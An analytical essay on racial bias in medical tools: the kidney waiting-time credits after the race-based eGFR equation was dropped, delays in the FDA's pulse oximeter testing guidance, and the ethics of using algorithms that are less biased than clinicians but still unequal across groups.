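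Credits can also cover time before the patient joined the list. Ordinarily, an adult who qualifies by eGFR starts to accumulate waiting time no earlier than the day of registration (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Only dialysis can give an earlier date. A white patient who had an eGFR of 19 but registered two years later gets no waiting time for those two years. The credit in effect assumes that a Black patient would have registered at once. Some wouldn't have, but the coefficient also delayed referral to the specialists who register patients. No record can show when each patient would otherwise have joined, so it seems reasonable to give Black patients the benefit of the doubt.

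If Williams is right that the race-aware figure was more accurate, the credits compensate for a delay that was justified. The accuracy tests can't show which figure was more accurate for patients near the threshold.

Programs started slowly. By July 5, 2023, halfway to the deadline, they had completed 6,103 credits, and 12 of the 232 programs had confirmed that they were finished.

### Whether more Black patients got kidneys

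Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives its results. The study covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credits totaling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the middle half ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 years.

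Khazanchi and colleagues measured the effect on transplants with an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the transplant rate before a policy begins and another to the rate afterwards. The lines show how far the rate jumped when the policy began and how steeply it rose or fell later. The figures are transplants per 1,000 listings, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
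|---|---|---|
| Jump when the policy began | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) |
| Change per month afterwards | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

(HCPLive prints the 0.6 without its minus sign, but the interval is centered below zero.)

Counts in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) help show how large the jump is. Dividing transplants by the time candidates spent on the list gives about 21 transplants a month per 1,000 Black registrations in the two years before the July 2022 ban, and 25 in the two years after. For everyone else, the rate rose from about 24 to 26. If the study's rate is also monthly, as its units suggest, a jump of 5.3 is an increase of up to a quarter.

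In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the later decline to the policy being a one-time correction of a historical wrong. Such a correction should have a temporary effect, because the people it moves up the waiting list get kidneys and leave the list. But the rate fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline doesn't show that Black candidates' relative gain had started to fade by mid-2025.

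The study's data began in January 2022, which leaves only a year to establish the earlier trend. The ban on race-based equations took effect in the middle of that year, so some of the jump could be a delayed result of the ban. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, instead compared candidates with similar characteristics and waiting times. They also found that transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black candidates after the policy, but not for other candidates. This makes a chance result less likely, though both studies used national transplant data and neither can fully separate the effects of the two policies.

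Simply comparing the years before and after the ban would have been much less convincing. Li reports that a Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased-donor transplant within a year of joining the list rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the ban. But it rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, though neither policy was meant to help them.

### Did other candidates lose kidneys?

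L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that the results suggest no harm to people of other races, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). That conclusion is a little too comforting, because a credit moves people up the queue without adding kidneys. Unless the supply happened to jump in the same month, or hospitals began to use kidneys they would have discarded, some of the extra transplants must have gone to Black candidates instead of candidates of other races.

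The study had 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If every extra kidney would otherwise have gone to one of those other candidates, their rate would have fallen by 5.3 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval excludes a fall that large but includes one of 1.8, which would account for three quarters of the extra kidneys. The best estimate, a fall of 0.6, would account for a quarter.

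Such a loss would not make the policy unfair. The candidates who moved down had been ahead partly because the old equation kept other people off the list. But a hospital explaining the policy to patients should not promise that nobody will be worse off.

The effect on survival is also uncertain. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients, which may be true of some individuals, but the death rates don't yet show it. In Li's figures, deaths on the waiting list fell between the two periods by 17% among Black candidates, 19% among white candidates and 29% among Hispanic candidates. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference in the trend between Black and other candidates. A transplant also prevents deaths over many years, and most of those years fall outside the period these studies cover.

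### Who got no credit

The 21,119 credited candidates were 37% of the Black candidates in the study. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fewer than one in three had received a credit and that this was surprisingly low. The two figures presumably count different groups of candidates. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a study by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit in the first year and that the share varied widely between transplant centers.

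Obayemi and colleagues looked in detail at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois. The center assigned staff to search its records for a year. The network's list had 274 Black candidates on it.

| Result of the search | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received a credit | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
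| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years, with an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney transplant.

The group of 104 is the hardest to interpret. Obayemi and colleagues treat all 274 as eligible and conclude that the policy reached only 40% of them. But the list contained Black candidates in general, and some of those without a qualifying result may never have been entitled to a credit. For example, a patient whose kidneys failed within a few weeks spent almost no time in the narrow range where the coefficient made a difference. Others surely had a qualifying test at a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose results the hospital couldn't see. Some clinics had reportedly erased their old race-based results. Northwestern's records don't show how many patients belong to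 each category.

This weakness affects patients unequally because, as with other selective labels, the people who got the least care have the fewest records. To get a credit, a patient needs a blood test from years ago, and people with a regular doctor and good insurance are more likely to have one. Schold points out that the policy could not address this kind of inequality. Someone who first learned of kidney disease in an emergency room may have suffered the longest delay and have no document to prove it.

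Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help patients find old results and requiring centers to document their efforts. Programs must still check newly listed candidates, so late claims remain possible. But the policy can't help people who never reached the list, and Garimella considers getting listed the main remaining barrier.

### Thirteen years of oximeter guidance

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. At least two people, or 15% of the group if that was more, were to have dark skin. The recommendation was not binding. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues later searched 767 public summaries of oximeter clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. Sleep Review reports the results:

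| Period | Summaries with any of the terms |
|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 17 of 412 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 12 of 87 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 67 of 268 (25.0%) |

A manufacturer whose summary lacks these terms may still have tested people with darker skin and not reported it. But the summaries that included the terms often described volunteers only as "dark" or "light", so buyers could learn little from them either.

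Even full compliance would have revealed little. MedTech Dive reports that the 2013 guidance called for 10 test subjects, so two with dark skin were enough. Suppose that an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even among people of the same skin tone. With two dark-skinned and eight light-skinned volunteers, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

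1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/8) = 1.2 points

and the test could reliably detect only differences of more than about 2.4 points. The English study of five oximeters found differences of 0.6 to 1.5 points. With 50 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned volunteers, the standard error falls to 0.26, and a difference of half a point becomes detectable. Taking more readings from the same ten people would help much less, because each person's error tends to repeat.

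The FDA warned about the problem in 2021, after the pandemic studies drew attention to it. Its advisory panel met in November 2022 and February 2024, and the agency published a discussion paper in 2023. It planned to issue new draft guidance in its 2024 fiscal year but did not do so until January 2025. In the draft, the FDA recommends testing oximeters on at least 150 people and comparing results between skin tone groups. It also asks manufacturers to retest oximeters already on the market and submit the data. The agency plans to publish a list of devices that perform equally well across skin tones.

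The public could comment until March 10, 2025. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that commenters wanted the guidance to match a standard that the International Organization for Standardization was developing, and wanted the FDA to explain why it needed so many more test subjects. The first request is reasonable, because a company that sells worldwide would otherwise have to run two different studies. As for the second, the arithmetic above largely explains the need for more subjects, although it doesn't show that 150 is the right number.

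The draft is still not in force, and the FDA's page for it is labeled "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's plan for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 puts the final version on its second-tier list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Guidance on AI-enabled devices is on the first-tier list. If the final version is published, it will again be a recommendation.

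Some pressure has come from elsewhere. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that Medtronic, which has a dominant share of the oximeter market, agreed to give its hospital customers in California labels and brochures warning that readings may be wrong on darker skin. A warning may prompt a nurse to order a blood test, but it doesn't correct the reading.

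### Why the kidney error was easier to fix

| | Kidney equation | Pulse oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | Any laboratory, for its own reports. The transplant network, for the whole waiting list | Manufacturers. The FDA, through clearance of new devices. Hospitals, through what they buy |
| Cost of the change | New software and staff time | New trials, and perhaps new sensors |
| Finding those harmed | Recalculate from old blood tests | Possible only where someone drew arterial blood at the same time |
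| Repair of past harm | Extra waiting time for some | None |

The most important difference may be that the transplant network controlled the kidney waiting list. Doctors and laboratories disagreed about the coefficient for years, but the network could end its use in transplantation with one vote and enforce the decision. No one has comparable control over the oximeters already in hospitals and homes. The FDA has the most power before a device goes on sale, so a stricter test would improve care only as hospitals replaced their old equipment.

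Hospitals can reduce the error without waiting for new technology, though. The oximeters in the English study differed so much that a hospital could do this with its next order if it knew which model worked best on dark skin. The FDA's planned public list may therefore be the most useful part of the draft, and the delay in finalizing the draft does more harm than delaying a testing standard alone would.

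The people affected by the kidney equation were also much easier to find than those affected by oximeter errors. The OPTN gave each transplant program a file of its Black candidates, with data on how each had qualified for waiting time. If the network had deleted race from its records along with the equation, nobody could have identified the candidates it owed waiting time. Hospital records usually contain the percentage an oximeter displayed but not the light signals behind it, so nobody can recalculate the reading. At best, a study like that of Fawzy and colleagues can estimate how many patients were affected.

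Another reason the kidney reform has repaired more than the oximeter reform is that one of the kidney equation's harms was repairable. Some people lost time in the transplant queue because of the equation, and the network that runs the queue can restore that time. But it can't restore kidney function that a patient lost because a specialist saw them too late, and candidates who died before 2023 got nothing. The oximeter reform can't undo the harm to a patient who went without oxygen or a drug in 2020, either.

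### A legal duty to look for bias

Students, patients and researchers did much of the work of exposing these errors. The 2024 federal nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to do part of this work. The health department issued the rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

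The duty took effect in May 2025. That October, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the duty in place. The department first issued rules under this law in 2016 and rewrote them in 2020 and 2024, so the duty could change, and anyone who relies on it should check the current text.

A hospital that did such a search in 2015 would have found the race coefficient within an afternoon but missed the oximeter error, because an oximeter has no race input. The rule's general ban on discrimination also covers oximeters, but its specific duty to search does not cover tools whose errors differ between groups for other reasons. To find the oximeter error, a hospital has to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in patients of different skin tones.

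## Whether being less biased than clinicians is enough

A hospital may compare an algorithm with its own clinicians, group by group, and find that the algorithm is biased but the clinicians are more biased. Whether to use the algorithm is then partly a moral question, which more data won't settle.

### The comparative argument

The case for using the algorithm is that every group does better with it than with the clinicians' decisions, which patients would get if the hospital refused it. Refusing it therefore harms patients in every group, including the one that critics of the algorithm want to protect.

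The conclusion follows from the premises, but either premise can be false. The first, that the hospital has only two options, is false if it can also buy a better algorithm or make the developer fix this one. The second must hold for everything that matters to patients, including false alarms. Whether it holds also depends on how the evaluator groups patients, since a score such as MELD can help Black patients and disadvantage women.

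Some patients can also be worse off with an algorithm that helps their group overall. If clinicians miss 30 of 100 ill patients and the algorithm misses 20, the algorithm may find 20 patients the clinicians missed but miss 10 the clinicians would have found. The best answer to those ten is that nobody could have identified them in advance, and each had a better chance of being diagnosed with the algorithm.

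### When the gap widens or one group loses

Imagine 1,000 ill patients, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and two tools that raise equally few false alarms.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 180 (20%) | 30 (30%) | 210 |
| Tool 1, for everyone | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 |
| Tool 2, for everyone | 45 (5%) | 35 (35%) | 80 |
| Tool 2, for group A only | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 |

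Tool 1 helps both groups but widens the gap between them from 10 to 15 points. A hospital that refused it for that reason would miss 10 more patients in group B and 135 more in group A. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that researchers who enforce equal results between groups often level down by default, which makes everyone worse off.

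The best reply is that a gap can itself do harm. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality is worse when it follows race, because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates disadvantage in the same families and neighborhoods. But Eidelson accepts that this objection fails if acting on it leaves the disadvantaged group worse off. For tool 1, the harm from five extra points of inequality would have to outweigh ten missed diagnoses in group B alone, which seems unlikely. The objection is stronger where patients compete, as on a transplant list. There, a score that moves group A up moves group B down, so both groups can gain only if the score also saves organs or uses them better.

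A hospital can also use tool 1 and lower the threshold for group B, so that it flags more patients in that group. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends this where an audit has shown that the tool underdiagnoses a group. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms in that group, so the method suits screening, where the follow-up carries little risk and a nurse can first check whether the patient is fit for a colonoscopy.

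Tool 2 makes group B worse off, so the comparative argument doesn't support using it for everyone. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, argue that in such cases a developer should sometimes release the tool only for the groups it serves well. Restricting tool 2 this way prevents nearly as many misses as tool 1 does and harms nobody. Their first real case is a breast cancer model that Cambridge researchers built on data from almost a million women. The researchers left out men, who get about one case for every hundred in women. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this because men lost nothing by being excluded, while a model built on so few men might have led to bad advice for them.

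Vandersluis and Savulescu's second, harder case is a model that Google trained to distinguish 26 skin conditions. Of its 16,530 training samples, 46 came from people with the darkest skin type. Melanoma is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients, which partly explains the shortage, but past mistreatment has also kept dark-skinned patients out of medical research. If such an app did dark-skinned users more harm than good, Vandersluis and Savulescu would still prefer a release that excluded them to a delay for everyone, along with extra services for the excluded patients and an urgent effort to collect the missing data. If the app only gave dark-skinned users more false alarms and still led to more treatment, they would release it to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group.

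This seems right for a single tool. But *Generalization*, a paper on AI that patients use directly, warns that if developers keep leaving out the same marginalized groups, they may add to the injustice that caused the shortage of data. A limited release also lets a developer start earning money before finishing the work, so the promise to collect more data needs an enforceable deadline.

### Injustice in accurate data

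Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that even a perfectly accurate algorithm can wrong people. In Hellman's main example, a woman's partner abuses her, which raises her risk of dying. A life insurer that charges her more for that reason is right about her risk, but it bases its decision on the abuse and adds to the harm the abuse has done her. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice and holds that it is a moral reason against the act, though other reasons can outweigh it.

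Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data wrong from injustice that causes real harm, which accurate data then reflect. The spending label in the care-management algorithm understated Black patients' needs, so a better label reduced the problem. But suppose discrimination has damaged a patient's health, and a hospital short of ventilators gives them to the patients most likely to survive. A more accurate survival score would still put this patient lower in the queue.

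One reply is that clinicians also compound injustice when they ration care by their own judgment. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports that Hellman agrees people and algorithms can both compound injustice, and regards the scale as what is new. Eidelson argues that a surgeon who refuses to operate on weak lungs would refuse whatever had weakened them, so the surgeon isn't making use of the injustice. Eidelson thinks Hellman's examples trouble us for other reasons, including that the decision further burdens somebody who is already badly off. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarizes an article in which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar view and proposes a duty not to add harm to people who are already unjustly worse off.

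Much of medicine is not open to the objection on either view, because poor health usually entitles a patient to more care. An algorithm that finds the sickest patients for a nursing program directs more care to people whom past injustice has made sicker. The objection applies when a bad prognosis counts against the patient, as in rationing. There it is an objection to the survival criterion, whether a person or a program applies it, so it is not a reason to go back to clinicians who apply the same criterion less accurately.

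### When every door is closed to the same people

A patient whose illness one doctor misses can see another doctor. Suppose that each doctor misses 20% of ill patients and that their errors are unrelated. An ill patient who sees three doctors then has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% chance that all three miss the illness. If all three rely on the same algorithm, and it misses 10% of ill patients, that chance rises to 10%. The algorithm has half the miss rate of a single doctor, yet more than twelve times as many of these patients go undiagnosed by all three. This can happen even if the algorithm treats groups equally, so an audit of group averages won't show it.

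Kathleen Creel and Hellman have written about this problem, and Creel helped to measure it in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which compared commercial systems that did the same task. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Buying from different companies therefore restores only part of the second chance. Updates didn't help much either. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement came on cases that all the other systems had got wrong, although these were 27% of the cases it could have fixed.

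The argument's weak point is its assumption that doctors' errors are unrelated. Toups and colleagues also compared skin disease models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images. The models tended to be right or wrong together more often than chance would produce, and the dermatologists did so even more. But the models agreed with one another more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists agreed about equally on both.

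So variation among clinicians offers less protection than the simple calculation suggests. It also mostly protects people who can pay for a second opinion, and a patient who will see only one doctor is better off with the algorithm that misses 10%. Patients should still be able to get a judgment that doesn't depend on the algorithm, such as one from a second reader who hasn't seen its output. This matters most for rules that apply nationwide. When the old kidney equation kept a patient off the transplant list, moving to another hospital that used it didn't help.

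### A bias that somebody knows about

Another objection is that clinicians are often unaware of their bias, whereas a hospital that keeps using an algorithm after an audit has found it biased has chosen to accept that bias. Most people judge a wrong more harshly when those responsible knew about it.

Whether a hospital knows about a bias affects how much it is to blame, but a missed diagnosis harms the patient equally whether or not the hospital knew. A hospital that has compared an algorithm with its clinicians also knows about the clinicians' bias. If knowledge counted only against the algorithm, hospitals could best avoid blame by never auditing their algorithms.

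The objection is much stronger when the bias is easy to correct. Once the manufacturer of the care-management algorithm knew that using a different label removed most of the bias, "less biased than doctors" would have been a poor defense of the original version, because the right comparison was with the corrected one.

Suppose that a tool prevents 200 missed diagnoses a year and that a corrected version, six months away, would prevent 300. A hospital that waits for the corrected version will miss 100 diagnoses that the current tool would have caught. Using the current tool avoids that loss, but it may reduce the pressure on the developer to finish the correction, and each month of extra delay means about eight more missed diagnoses. Using the tool now is better unless doing so delays the correction by more than a year. A hospital should therefore get the developer to commit to a date in writing.

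### Algorithms as evidence

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, which is a reason to use algorithms even if they aren't less biased today. Proving that a person discriminated is hard because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. An investigator can change one fact about a person and rerun the algorithm. The investigator can also ask which outcome the developers told it to predict, which inputs they supplied and whose data they used, and work out how much each choice contributed to a gap between groups. Any gap that remains may reflect disadvantages that arose before the decision.

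Reading the code is not enough to detect discrimination, and Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim conditional on a legal duty to store the training data and open it to examination. They think that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They also note that disadvantaged groups can benefit from greater accuracy alone. In their study of New York bail decisions, an algorithm could in principle have cut the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime, and nine in ten of those in jail were Black or Hispanic.

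The medical cases support both the claim about evidence and its condition. Researchers could trace the care-management algorithm's bias to its label because they had each patient's score, costs and illnesses. Nobody outside the manufacturers can examine an oximeter's calibration curve in the same way. Openness makes a bias easier to prove but doesn't force anyone to remove it, and the race coefficient stayed in use long after it was published. Language models are harder to inspect, though an auditor can give one the same case thousands of times, which would be impractical with a doctor.

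### Is the human baseline neutral?

The comparative argument uses clinicians' current performance as its baseline, so a tool that cuts a group's miss rate from 60% to 40% counts as a gain. A patient in that group could fairly object that the 60% rate was itself unjust, and that improving on it does little to show that the tool is fair.

The objection is sound, but it isn't a reason for the hospital to refuse the tool. The human baseline predicts what will happen to patients if the hospital refuses, even if the clinicians' record is unjust. But an unjust record can't serve as a standard of what patients are owed. The hospital should therefore use the tool if nothing better is available, and should still regard any remaining gap between groups as its responsibility.

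A developer who had no part in the clinicians' bias can fairly claim credit for a tool that reduces it. But a hospital that trains and supervises those clinicians is partly responsible for the bias it compares the tool with, and could have been improving their decisions in the meantime. A single measurement of clinicians' performance also goes out of date. If better training cut their miss rate to 35%, the tool's 40% miss rate would no longer be an improvement.

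### Unequal corrections in organ allocation

If being less biased than the old system isn't enough, designers have to decide which remaining disadvantages to correct. In US organ allocation, they have done this unevenly. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on the scoring systems used to allocate organs. The table lists the adjustments they describe, plus the waiting-time credits for kidneys.

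| Organ | Who benefits | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | Women | 1.33 points |
| Liver | Patients with liver cancer | Exception points |
| Lung | Patients who are hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15% of the score |
| Lung | Children and people who once donated an organ | 25% of the score |
| Kidney | Black candidates whom the old equation delayed | Extra waiting time |

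None of the scores gives points for poverty or for a late referral, although both keep patients from getting organs. Candidates may register at several transplant centers, which helps those who can afford to travel.

Several principles could justify treating groups differently. A score meant to predict death should be corrected when it predicts badly for some group, which is the usual defense of the points for women. Some patients are physically incompatible with most donor organs, which is why height counts for lungs. An institution has a special reason to correct delays that its own rules caused, which would justify the kidney credits. Poverty doesn't fit neatly under any of these principles and is also harder to verify than blood type.

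Each principle is reasonable, but the network doesn't apply them consistently. It considers height when allocating lungs but not livers, although height also affects which livers a patient can receive. The original index of kidney quality rated kidneys from Black donors as about 20% more likely to fail, which led hospitals to discard more of them. Removing race barely changed how well the index ranked kidneys (0.639 against 0.640, where 0.5 is no better than guessing), so accuracy was a weak reason for keeping race in the index.

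Dale and colleagues propose separating prediction from allocation. The score would only estimate risk, and any points for fairness would be added openly afterwards. People could then see each correction and would probably argue about it. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. Nearly everyone approved of algorithms that ignored group membership. In hiring, liberals approved just as much of algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups, while conservatives rated these as badly as algorithms that favored the privileged. Opinions on bail split by race instead of by politics. Telling participants that the system was unjust made no difference. Corrections hidden inside a formula may last longer because they avoid this disagreement,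 but patients who lose places because of them deserve to know why.

### Whether correction creates a duty to repair

Replacing a formula helps future patients. The institution may also owe something to past patients, depending on the harm it did them. That harm exists even if no one corrects the formula. The correction mainly provides evidence of which patients were harmed and what they lost.

*Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) derives some duties to compensate from a broader duty either not to harm people or to make good the harm. On that view, an institution need not have done wrong to owe compensation. A transplant network that relied in good faith on the best equation available could still owe patients the waiting time they lost because of it, though it would owe nothing to a patient whose race-aware estimate was correct.

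Repair can also harm people who did nothing wrong, such as the candidates whom the kidney credits moved down the list. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that people who benefit innocently from an injustice have a duty to give up their gains. As Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* explains, the main arguments for that duty would also oblige victims to accept the compensation, which nobody believes. The kidney credits don't depend on such a duty, because the network has the right to assign places in the queue and a candidate has no claim to keep one that came from a faulty rule. This reasoning would not justify taking back a transplanted kidney.

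Nobody can list the patients who went without oxygen because of the oximeter's errors. Manufacturers and hospitals could still owe something to the affected group, such as paying for better devices in the clinics that serve it. Clinicians' biased decisions have also harmed patients, but they rarely leave records that anyone could use to calculate what those patients are owed. If only traceable errors lead to claims, institutions will have a reason to keep fewer records, so a duty to repair harm should come with a duty to preserve the data.
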